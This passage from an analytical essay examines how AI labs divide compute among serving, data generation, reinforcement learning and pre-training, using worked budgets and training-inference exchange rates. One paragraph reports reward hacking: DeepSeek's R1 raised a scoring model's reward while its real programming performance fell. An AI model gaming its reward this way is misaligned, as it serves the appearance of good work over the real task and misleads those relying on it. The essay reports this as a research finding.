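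These results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the large labs don't publish their results. The large labs probably have better scheduling software, but they also train agents on tasks that can take hours. The 70 percent in the worked example is therefore plausible for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how much of a lab's total compute goes to reinforcement learning.

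### How large reinforcement learning has become

Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. DeepSeek reports using 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, another 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 to create the 800,000 examples, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the pre-training of V3, which both models started from, and earlier experiments with a smaller model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute.

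These details imply that R1-Zero generated at most about 0.2 trillion tokens, even if every attempt reached the maximum length. Outsiders' estimates were higher before DeepSeek published them. For R1, Epoch AI's 2025 article used an estimate of about $1 million, 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens.

DeepSeek's figures also allow an estimate of utilisation. V3 has 37 billion active parameters. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 2N and 6N rules. At full speed, the chips could have done about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 101,000 chip-hours. This implies an overall utilisation of about 4 percent, compared with 14 percent in the example of a million problems. The rules leave out attention and some extra passes through the model, so the real figure was somewhat higher, but still low.

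Other labs increased reinforcement learning quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much of it to train o3 as it had for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning from around $1 million to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

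This growth can't continue at the same rate. Epoch AI pointed out that once reasoning training is as large as the rest of a training run, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training that grew tenfold every few months would reach that size within about a year. Until then, data generation could grow much faster than serving, partly because it had started from almost nothing.

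### Problems, verifiers and variety

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a lab needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Computing power is the easiest of the three to buy.

The problems also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts that are all correct or all wrong, and 85 percent of groups will be like that if the model solves the problem either 99 percent or 1 percent of the time. As a model improves, more of the lab's problems become too easy, so the lab needs new ones just to keep the same amount of computing useful.

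DeepSeek's reasoning problems for R1 included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. Epoch AI warned that labs might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems to keep scaling.

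Models can help create problems whose answers can be checked automatically. DeepSeek had collected more than 7,600 programming contest problems whose official tests weren't public. It had an older model write programs that generated possible tests, removed any test that a known correct solution failed, and chose tests that caught known wrong solutions. Writing and filtering tests also takes inference, so a shortage of checkable problems can lead a lab to use more compute on data generation.

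Training on one kind of problem doesn't necessarily help much with another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on mathematics and fitted curves to its scores. On a mathematics benchmark, the curve reached half its maximum gain after about 4,200 GPU-hours. On a coding benchmark, reaching half the maximum gain would take more than a million GPU-hours of the same mathematics training. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so the exact number means little, but it suggests that labs need suitable problems in each field.

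A model can learn to exploit a weak verifier. DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful R1's answers were. In one test, this score kept rising during training while R1's performance on programming problems fell. R1 was learning to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the scoring model for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. In writing and other fields with no reliable verifier, training on more rollouts can make a model worse.

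Training a model on its own successful attempts can also make those attempts too similar. *SRT* found that attempts at the same problem were often very similar from one pass through the training problems to the next, and that the overlap grew as training went on. If all 16 attempts use the same method, the model is less likely to discover a better one, and the group is more likely to be all correct or all wrong. Khatri and colleagues adopt a common adjustment to the training rule meant to keep outputs varied. *SRT* uses the similarity to reduce computation by predicting parts of new attempts from old ones.

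Rejection sampling has a related bias. It produces most of its examples from problems the model can already solve, and none from those where every attempt fails. A lab can make more attempts at the hard problems, but if the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, each correct solution takes about 10 million tokens at the attempt length used above.

### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what a lab gets from more reinforcement learning. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

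gain = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has reached half of the maximum gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, increasing compute tenfold from C_mid raises the model from 50 to 91 percent of the maximum gain, and another tenfold increase raises it to 99 percent.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its predictions closely matched the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the maximum depends on the training setup. Correcting a small numerical mismatch between the generating and training software raised it from 52 percent of test problems to 61 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover this work, notes that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with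 a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Each curve also assumes a fixed set of problems. In these experiments, the extra computing went into more passes through the same 53,000 or so problems, and new ones might have kept the scores rising. Scores may not even level off within the range labs care about. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted its results well with both an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't.

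Ord reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the source of the estimate that matching 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord uses the o1 charts and OpenAI's chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and o3 raised an AIME score from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord also found a version of the o1 charts with numbers on the horizontal axis, which answers one of the doubts in Epoch AI's reply.

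Ord argues that reinforcement learning has been good value only because labs started with so little of it. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1 percent to the cost of pre-training and o3's added 10 percent, the tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Without it, users would have had to pay for three times as many thinking tokens to get the same gain. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 times the cost of pre-training to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading labs were close to this point, and that they might manage one or two more jumps before cheap scaling ended.

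Epoch AI replies that better methods can change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as much with each tenfold increase in computing as a recipe like DeepSeek's. If a lab doubled the slope in Ord's comparison, it would need 100 times more reinforcement learning, rather than 10,000 times more, to match 100 times more thinking. Their experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so this only illustrates how sensitive Ord's figure is to the slope.

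Studies of how to divide training compute disagree on whether reinforcement learning should keep getting a larger share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 percent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best share first rises with the total budget and then falls. Neither study comes close to the scale of a leading lab.

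Another objection to Ord's argument is that thinking can become a lasting training gain. A lab can generate long chains once, keep the good ones and train a model that reaches the same answers with fewer tokens. Suppose the million problems above were enough to reduce a typical answer from 10,000 tokens to 1,000. Generation and training took 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP, and each shorter answer saves 1.8 × 10^15. The savings would equal the compute used after about 71 million answers. A service that handles a billion requests a day would reach that number in less than two hours.

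The tenfold reduction is a hypothetical figure, and it's hard to tell how often labs achieve anything like it. GPT-5.2's lower token count on FrontierMath may be an example, but a larger model, better pre-training or better reinforcement learning could also explain it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare several generations of models at equal token budgets and change one part of the training at a time. The labs could do this, but outsiders can't because they only have access to the finished models.

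## What it would take for the two pressures to offset: a worked budget

The two pressures offset only if total compute for research and training grows by the same factor as compute for serving. That total includes pre-training and experiments, which don't grow just because models think for longer, so data generation has to grow faster than serving to make up for them.

### The condition for an offset

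Let S, D and R be the shares of a lab's chip time that go to serving, data generation and everything else, so that S + D + R = 1. R includes pre-training, the training updates in reinforcement learning, experiments and staff use.

Suppose the compute needed for serving grows by a factor s, the compute needed for data generation grows by a factor d, and the compute needed for everything else stays the same. Both factors include efficiency gains, so if answers become ten times as long but each token takes a fifth as much compute, s is 2.

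The lab now needs sS for serving, dD for data generation and R for everything else. If it divides its chips in proportion to these needs,

new serving share = sS / (sS + dD + R)

For an offset, the new share has to equal the old one:

sS / (sS + dD + R) = S

Dividing both sides by S and multiplying by the denominator gives

s = sS + dD + R

The right-hand side is the lab's total need, as a multiple of the compute it started with. Serving therefore keeps its share only if the total grows by the same factor as serving does. To find how much data generation that takes, subtract sS and R from both sides:

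dD = s(1 − S) − R

Since 1 − S is the same as D + R, the right-hand side equals s(D + R) − R, which can also be written as D + (s − 1)(D + R). Dividing by D gives the condition:

d = 1 + (s − 1)(D + R)/D

Research and training as a whole must grow by (s − 1)(D + R). Since R is fixed, all of that growth has to come from data generation. So d must be larger than s unless R is zero, and the smaller data generation is at the start, the larger d must be.

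### Three ways data generation could grow

The starting shares are Dean's guess for a leading lab in 2024, with 33 percent of compute for serving, 20 percent for synthetic data and 47 percent for everything else. The 47 percent consists of 24 for pre-training, 16 for post-training, 4 for experiments, 2 for monitoring and 1 for staff use. The example assumes a lab with 100 chips, where serving doubles from 33 chips to 66. The table shows how many chips each use needs, with its share of the total in brackets.

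| | Serving | Data generation | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 (33%) | 20 (20%) | 47 (47%) | 100 |
| Equal growth (d = 2) | 66 (43%) | 40 (26%) | 47 (31%) | 153 |
| Equal additions (d = 2.65) | 66 (40%) | 53 (32%) | 47 (28%) | 166 |
| Unchanged serving share (d = 4.35) | 66 (33%) | 87 (43.5%) | 47 (23.5%) | 200 |

If serving and data generation both double while other uses of compute stay fixed, serving's share still rises by ten percentage points. Both gain share from the other uses, and serving gains more because it started larger. If both kept doubling, serving's share would approach 33/53, or 62 percent. The division of compute can therefore change even if reasoning models raise both kinds of demand at the same rate.

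Equal additions come closer to offsetting each other. Serving and data generation each need 33 more chips, so half of the added chips go to serving. Serving started with a third of the total, so its share rises to 40 percent. Equal additions always move serving's share towards one half, and leave it unchanged only if it was already one half.

Serving stays at 33 percent only if data generation adds 67 chips, about two for every one that serving adds. Data generation then uses more of the lab's compute than serving does.

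The requirement is much harder to meet when serving grows more. If answers become ten times as long and the lab finds no savings, s is 10 and data generation has to grow about 31-fold, which would leave less than 5 percent of the compute for everything else.

Data generation can grow very fast. OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning tenfold between o1 and o3. But the number of chips this kind of growth adds depends on the starting size. If rollouts use one of a lab's 100 chips, a tenfold increase adds nine. If the lab began with 33 chips on serving, data generation would need to add 67 for the two pressures to offset.

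### How much the answer depends on the starting split

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and R&D, Epoch's term for research and training. Epoch gives no share for data generation, so I again assume 20 of every 100 chips, which leaves 30 for everything else. Serving doubles from 50 chips to 100.

With equal growth, the lab needs 100 chips for serving, 40 for data generation and 30 for everything else, and serving's share rises from 50 to 59 percent. With equal additions, data generation needs 70 chips instead of 40, and the pressures offset exactly: serving stays at 50 percent, with data generation at 35 and everything else at 15. The condition gives the same result, since d = 1 + 50/20 = 3.5 takes data generation from 20 chips to 70. Two labs could each add as many chips for data generation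 as for serving, and the pressures would offset at only one of them.

The required factor doesn't change much with serving's share alone. If data generation had 20 percent of compute spending, the factor would be 4.7 for OpenAI in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates serving took about 26 percent. It would be 4 for Anthropic in 2025, when Epoch AI puts serving at about 40 percent, and just under 6 for the Chinese company Z.ai in the first half of 2025, when serving took only about 5 percent.

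The starting share of data generation matters far more. In the next table, serving again starts at 33 percent of compute and doubles, and only the split of the other 67 percent varies.

| Data generation at the start | Everything else at the start | Growth needed in data generation | Chips for data generation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 14.4-fold | 5 → 72 |
| 10% | 57% | 7.7-fold | 10 → 77 |
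| 20% | 47% | 4.35-fold | 20 → 87 |
| 31% | 36% | 3.2-fold | 31 → 98 |
| 50% | 17% | 2.3-fold | 50 → 117 |

Data generation has to add 67 chips in every row, but the relative size of that increase depends on how much data generation the lab already does.

The 31 percent row counts rollouts as data generation, which Dean's 20 percent does not. If rollouts take 70 percent of the chip time in post-training's 16 percent share, as in the example of a million problems, they add 11 points to data generation. Including them lowers the required growth from 4.35-fold to about 3.2-fold, although the lab's chips are doing the same work.

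Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to a real lab. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest covers synthetic data, experiments and other research, which they had no figures to separate. Even the final runs include some data generation, because they include reinforcement learning. The published numbers are consistent with a lab using either a twentieth or half of its compute to generate data.

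### The squeeze on pre-training and experiments

Everything else loses share in all three cases, and it loses most when serving's share holds steady. Its new share is then R/s, so when serving doubles, its share halves from 47 percent to 23.5. If the loss is spread proportionally, pre-training goes from 24 percent of the lab's compute to 12, and experiments go from 4 percent to 2. None of this would show in the split between serving and research, which stays the same.

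Whether these uses also lose chips depends on how many the lab has in total. Suppose it still has 100 chips and divides them in the proportions that keep serving at 33 percent. Everything else drops from 47 chips to 23.5. Serving still has 33 chips but now needs 66, so the lab has to shorten its models' thinking, limit how much customers can use them or turn some customers away.

Equal growth would also be difficult on a fixed budget. Serving and data generation together would need 106 chips, more than the lab would have even if it stopped all other work.

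If the budget doubles to 200 chips, serving gets the 66 it needs and data generation gets 87. That leaves 47 for everything else, including pre-training and experiments, which is the same number as before but half the share. This follows from the derivation, where the lab's total need grows by the factor s whenever serving keeps its share, so a budget that also grows by s meets every need. Holding serving's share steady requires the largest budget of the three cases. To leave everything else at its old size, equal growth requires only 153 chips and equal additions 166.

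Doubling the budget is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. But the compute for a particular use can fall even as the total budget grows. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

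### If everything else grows too

The calculation's weakest assumption is that everything else stays constant, partly because a lab that generates more data usually trains on it, and training updates count as "everything else." If the 67 added chips are split 70 to 30, as when the lab trained on all 16 attempts at each problem, about 47 go to generation and 20 to updates. Data generation then has to grow only 3.35-fold for serving to keep its share. If the lab keeps one attempt in 16, updates take very little time and the required growth is still more than fourfold.

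Labs may also want larger pre-training runs and more experiments for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning models. If everything else grows by a factor r, the condition becomes

d = (s(D + R) − rR)/D

With Dean's shares, if serving doubles and everything else stays flat (r = 1), data generation has to grow 4.35-fold, as before. If everything else grows by half, data generation has to grow about 3.2-fold, and if everything else doubles, it only has to double. In that last case, equal growth in serving and data generation is enough for the two to offset, but only because pre-training and experiments have also doubled.

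Serving's share could even fall if a lab gets plenty of new chips. Suppose its budget quadruples to 400 chips, while serving needs 66 and data generation 87. If the lab puts the remaining 247 into pre-training and experiments, serving's share drops to 16.5 percent, even though customers have all the compute they need.

A steady serving share is therefore weak evidence that data generation has offset longer thinking. A lab that spends 33 percent of its compute on serving and 20 percent on data generation keeps both shares if it doubles every use. If it instead doubles serving, increases data generation 4.35-fold and leaves everything else alone, serving stays at 33 percent but data generation rises to 43.5 percent. Telling these cases apart requires figures for data generation itself, which labs seldom publish.

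## The argument from trading training compute for inference compute

In the worked budget, data generation had to grow much faster than serving to keep the division of compute steady. A lab might keep it steady anyway if one particular split gave users what they want with the least compute. The best theoretical argument for such a split comes from two Epoch AI articles. In the first, Villalobos and Atkinson catalogued ways to save training compute by using more inference compute, and vice versa. In the second, Ege Erdil used their results to argue that a lab should spend comparable amounts of compute on each. Inference here means serving users, so data generation counts as training.

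### Ways to swap training for inference

In their 2023 report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how many orders of magnitude of compute each technique can save without changing a model's performance.

Developers can reduce inference compute by training a smaller model on more text. The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users can train on far more text than that, which researchers call overtraining. The model then needs less compute to process each token because it has fewer parameters, and the additional text makes up for its smaller size. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining can cut the compute per token by up to a factor of 5 (0.7 orders of magnitude) in exchange for 16 times as much training compute (1.2 orders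 of magnitude). A developer can also prune a trained model, which means deleting its smallest weights, training it again, and repeating the process. Removing a fifth of the weights each round until only a tenth remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

Other techniques reduce training compute by using more inference compute. In repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer keeps the best. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the tradeoff using results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. When the system could submit only ten of its attempts, 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. When it could easily check every attempt, six orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced three or more of training compute, although this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

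Game-playing programs can use more inference compute by searching through more possible moves before each turn. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more search. Villalobos and Atkinson extended these experiments and found that the rate depended on how well the program played. For weak programs, it took about 40 times more search to replace ten times more training. For strong ones, about 13 times more search could replace about 40 times more training, but close to perfect play, the trade was no longer possible.

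Villalobos and Atkinson also listed chain-of-thought prompting, but they had too little data to estimate its rate. OpenAI released o1 the following year.

These rates apply to the compute for a single answer, but a lab needs compute for every answer its model gives. Suppose 300 million people each ask a model one question a day for a year, and each question takes 1,000 tokens. The model would process about 110 trillion tokens. If it is the size of GPT-3, that takes roughly ten times as much compute as training it by the Chinchilla rule. The lab would save compute by training a smaller model for longer.

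### Why the cheapest split is a balanced one

Erdil's article for Epoch AI starts from the coincidence that training a model and generating tokens for a year took nearly equal amounts of compute, when either could have taken hundreds of times more than the other. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day at the time, or 36 trillion a year. Labs trained their models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

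Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to serve it. If ten times more training compute lets the lab give users the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 zettaFLOP on each, and its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

For the general case, let T be the compute for training and I the compute for inference. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training save α orders of magnitude of inference. If the lab moves along this trade by a small amount t, its total becomes

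10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

At the cheapest split, a small move in either direction can't reduce the total, so the derivative at t = 0 is zero:

ln(10) × (βT − αI) = 0

This gives βT = αI, and therefore

training share = T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

If a lab can offset a 10 percent cut in either training or inference compute with a 10 percent increase in the other, it should use half of its compute for training. When one is much larger, cutting it by 10 percent frees more compute than increasing the smaller one by 10 percent uses.

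In Erdil's main example, a lab has 300 zettaFLOP, and one order of magnitude more training compute saves two orders of magnitude of inference compute, so β is 1 and α is 2. Suppose the lab starts with 150 zettaFLOP on each side. It could keep performance the same by using 0.1 orders of magnitude more training compute and 0.2 less inference compute. The total would fall to 150 × 10^0.1 + 150 × 10^−0.2, or about 283 zettaFLOP, so the even split used about 17 zettaFLOP more than necessary. The formula puts two thirds of the compute into training, which gives 200 zettaFLOP for training and 100 for inference. From there, the same move raises the total to about 315 zettaFLOP, and the opposite move raises it to about 317.

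Applying the formula to Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates gives training shares between 37 and 67 percent.

| Technique | Training (orders of magnitude) | Inference (orders of magnitude) | Cheapest training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Repeated sampling, few submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
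| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These rates are averages over the whole range of each technique, while the formula requires the rate at a lab's current split. But one side of the split would be ten times as large as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the estimates is close to that.

The argument is much stronger against extreme splits than for any particular balanced one. If α and β are equal, a lab that uses a third of its compute for training needs only 6 percent more total compute than a lab with an even split. At a quarter it needs 15 percent more, and at a tenth, 67 percent more.

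Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. If a lab raises its training share from 50 to 70 percent, it gets only 1.4 times as much training compute. Because returns to training are logarithmic, the extra compute adds little, and the lab might do better to use it to serve more customers. Amodei used 50 percent as a simplified figure. He expected the real share to vary, but not to be anywhere near 5 or 95 percent.

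Erdil's derivation holds performance fixed and minimises compute, whereas a real lab has a certain number of chips and wants to do as much as possible with them. A later Epoch AI article covers this case. It starts from the fact that a lab can train a model once and then run any number of copies. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, and a better-trained model does more work with the same inference compute, so

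output = constant × I × T^c

where c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that one order of magnitude of training saves, or α/β. For a fixed total, output is highest when T = cI. The training share is then c/(1 + c), the same as in Erdil's result. If c is 1, a lab that doubles both training and inference gets four times the output.

### Newer estimates of the exchange rate

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of MIRI's technical governance team, estimated this trade-off for recent language models in an analysis that doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6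 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which gives a training share of 58 percent. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives a share of 54 percent.

Counting tokens also overstates how much inference compute the extra training saves, because models trained with more compute are usually larger and use more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times as much compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The extra training then reduces inference FLOP by a factor of only 4.6, and the training share falls to 40 percent. Sparse models need a smaller correction. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute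 as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that ratio, the training share is about 50 percent.

All of these shares are still in the middle of the range. The larger weakness is that the comparison uses different models, which may also differ in data and training methods. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates by outsiders.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period. If so, a lab can't replace training with ever-longer thinking. But the models that wrote the most in this data may have been less efficient. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead gave the same models increasingly large token budgets. About 8 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and the latest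 models were still improving beyond 100 million. On a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra inference seems to help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

Another way to estimate the rate is to calculate how much more training compute a model would need to match a reasoning model's performance. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as pre-training compute increased, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much, although o1 probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o.

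For the two Claude models that Ord later compared, the central estimate was that the gain was equivalent to about ten times more training, within a range from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, which multiplied that by another 10 to 20. If 20 to 60 times as many tokens replaced ten times more training, the formula gives a training share of 57 to 64 percent. But reasoning training produced part of the gain, so the tokens alone replaced less than ten times more training, and the share should be higher.

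A more controlled experiment gives a much lower figure. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same questions with and without a chain of thought, then trained smaller models on one kind of answer or the other. On open-ended and mathematical tasks, 3-billion-parameter models trained to reason came close to 14-billion-parameter models trained to answer directly. On open-ended tasks, reasoning multiplied inference compute by about 7, so the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 1.5 times as much compute per answer as the 14-billion-parameter direct model.

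If both sizes had the same amount of pre-training text, pre-training the small model took 4.7 times less compute. At that rate, the training share that minimizes total compute is only about 21 percent. This figure leaves out the compute the large model used to write the examples, which a lab would count as data generation. The result also depends on the task. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning took 10 to 15 times as much inference compute and helped less consistently.

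### From a balanced split to an offset

Erdil's result gives the cheapest split at one moment. Whether the two pressures offset depends on how that split moves when something changes.

Suppose α and β are equal, and a lab uses 100 units of compute to train a model and 100 to serve it. If the number of requests then doubles and the lab keeps the same model, it needs 100 + 200 = 300 units. The lab would use the least compute by spending about 141 units on training and 141 on serving, or 283 in total. The better-trained model needs 29 percent less compute per answer, so serving grows by only 41 percent and the split stays even. The same is true if users want better answers, as long as the exchange rate doesn't change. The argument therefore predicts an offset when only demand has changed.

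But the lab has little reason to respond in this way, because it saves 17 units out of 300, and only after it has trained a new model. Erdil's calculation also assumes that developers know in advance how much demand they will face. Amodei told Patel that a lab decides how much compute to buy long before using it. The lab has a target for how to split that compute, but the actual split "gets determined by demand". If more customers come than the lab expected, research gets less compute.

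The calculation also treats training as a single quantity, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. If a lab with the same proportions used as much compute for serving as for final runs alone, serving would get only 9 percent of its total compute. If it used as much for serving as for all its research and training, serving would get half. Either split could count as parity, and under either one the lab could generate a lot of training data or very little.

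### When reasoning changes the exchange rate

Reasoning models also made long chains of thought much more useful, which changes α and β themselves. Suppose ten times more training compute raises a model's score by *a* points, and ten times more inference compute raises it by *b* points. Then α/β equals *a*/*b*, and the training share that minimizes total compute is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If reasoning doubles *b* and leaves *a* unchanged, an even split becomes one third training and two thirds inference. The split stays even only if *a* also doubles.

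This rule also works for more than two uses of compute. The split that reaches a given score with the least total compute gives each use an amount proportional to the points that a tenfold increase in its compute would add.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives rough figures for this rule. Ord guesses that an improvement the size of the one between two GPT generations would take 100 times more pre-training, 1,000 times more inference, or 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in each therefore adds a half, a third and a sixth of a generation, respectively. These fractions happen to add up to one, so they are also the shares of compute the rule gives. The other rows of the table show what happens if some of the returns double.

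| | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning twice as effective | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Longer thinking twice as effective | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Both twice as effective | 33% | 22% | 44% |

Ord doesn't draw this conclusion, and the figures leave out experiments and are too rough to base a budget on. In these figures, if longer thinking and reinforcement learning both become twice as effective, serving's share still rises from 33 to 44 percent, because pre-training hasn't improved. To keep serving at 33 percent, reinforcement learning would have to become five times as effective instead of twice. This is the same condition as in the worked budget, but applied to returns rather than chips.

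On Ord's figures, a lab should also use half as much compute for reinforcement learning as for serving. Labs used far less than that for their first reasoning models, so they had good reason to increase reinforcement learning compute quickly, regardless of whether serving grew. Once it reaches half of serving compute, it should grow only as fast as serving unless the returns change again.

It's hard to tell whether the returns to thinking are still rising. Ruiloba Portilla fitted a line to scores and token counts for each half-year of releases and found no consistent trend in the slopes, though the number of tokens that models could use productively grew on most of the benchmarks. AISI did find that newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones, especially on hard tasks.

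If AISI is right, training both raises the score directly and makes each inference token more useful, so the simple rule undervalues it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives this effect in a simple mathematical model. As long as more training keeps increasing the returns to inference, the split that uses the least compute includes more training than a fixed exchange rate would give. An offset is therefore more plausible if training and inference reinforce each other than if one replaces the other.

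A lab can also make thinking more valuable by planning for it during pre-training. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared 106 small models under fixed training and inference budgets. A 37-million-parameter model could make about 24 attempts with the compute a 901-million-parameter model used for one. On all eight tasks, the best overtrained model was more likely to get at least one attempt right than the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule. On one word-prediction test, the figures were 50 percent for the overtrained model and 27 percent for the Chinchilla model.

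Roberts and colleagues' largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and their measure assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. They also fixed both budgets in advance, so their results don't give the best split between training and inference. But the results do show that the exchange rate depends partly on how a lab designs its models, so a rate measured on earlier models may not apply to models designed for long thinking.

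### Training happens once, serving every day

In the formula, I is all the inference a model does before the lab replaces it. If the lab's total compute stays constant, how often it replaces its models doesn't affect the yearly split between training and inference. A lab that replaces its models twice as often does half as much inference with each one, so each training run should be half as large, and the yearly totals stay the same.

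When a lab is growing, most of its compute spending in a given year can go to training, even if each model costs as much to run as to train. In another of Amodei's stylised examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run the next year, so its lifetime split is even. But in the year the lab runs this model, it also spends $10 billion on training the next one, so training accounts for 91 percent of that year's compute spending. If growth slowed and the next model cost only $1 billion, training's share would fall to 50 percent, even if the models thought for just as long.

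Serving is also cheaper because it comes after training. Erdil mentions that chips improve and that future spending counts for less, both of which favour inference. Software improves as well. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI imagines a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. At the fastest rate of improvement it considers, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A lab that expects this has less reason to pay for extra training now to save on inference later. These savings matter less for users who always want the best model.

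### Where the trade runs out

If the conclusion fails, Erdil thinks the most plausible reason is that the known trades "run out of steam". Villalobos and Atkinson expect most techniques to save only about one order of magnitude of compute, and combinations of techniques to save two or three. Overtraining and pruning both work by making the model smaller, so a lab probably can't get the full benefit of both.

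Labs have already used a good part of this range. Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter, which is more than 40 times the Chinchilla ratio. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size by about 40 percent a year. The analysis cites one study that puts the smallest practical size at around 30 percent of the optimum, and another that found that very small models fail to learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they get.

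Long thinking and distillation give labs new ways to trade training compute for inference compute, so the range may be wider now than it was in 2023. But if a lab has already reduced its models' compute per answer as far as it can, more training won't reduce it further. Suppose such a lab splits its compute evenly between training and serving users, and then its users' requests double. Serving grows from 100 units to 200 while training stays at 100, so serving's share rises from 50 to 67 percent.

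## How serving and data generation compete for chips and affect each other

When requests to a lab's models double, the lab can't always double its chips right away. Until new ones arrive, it has to move chips from research to serving, and data generation is the easiest work to take them from because it runs on nearly the same hardware and software as serving. Serving and data generation also affect each other over months, since training data changes both the cost of serving customers and how much they use the models.

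### The same chips at different hours

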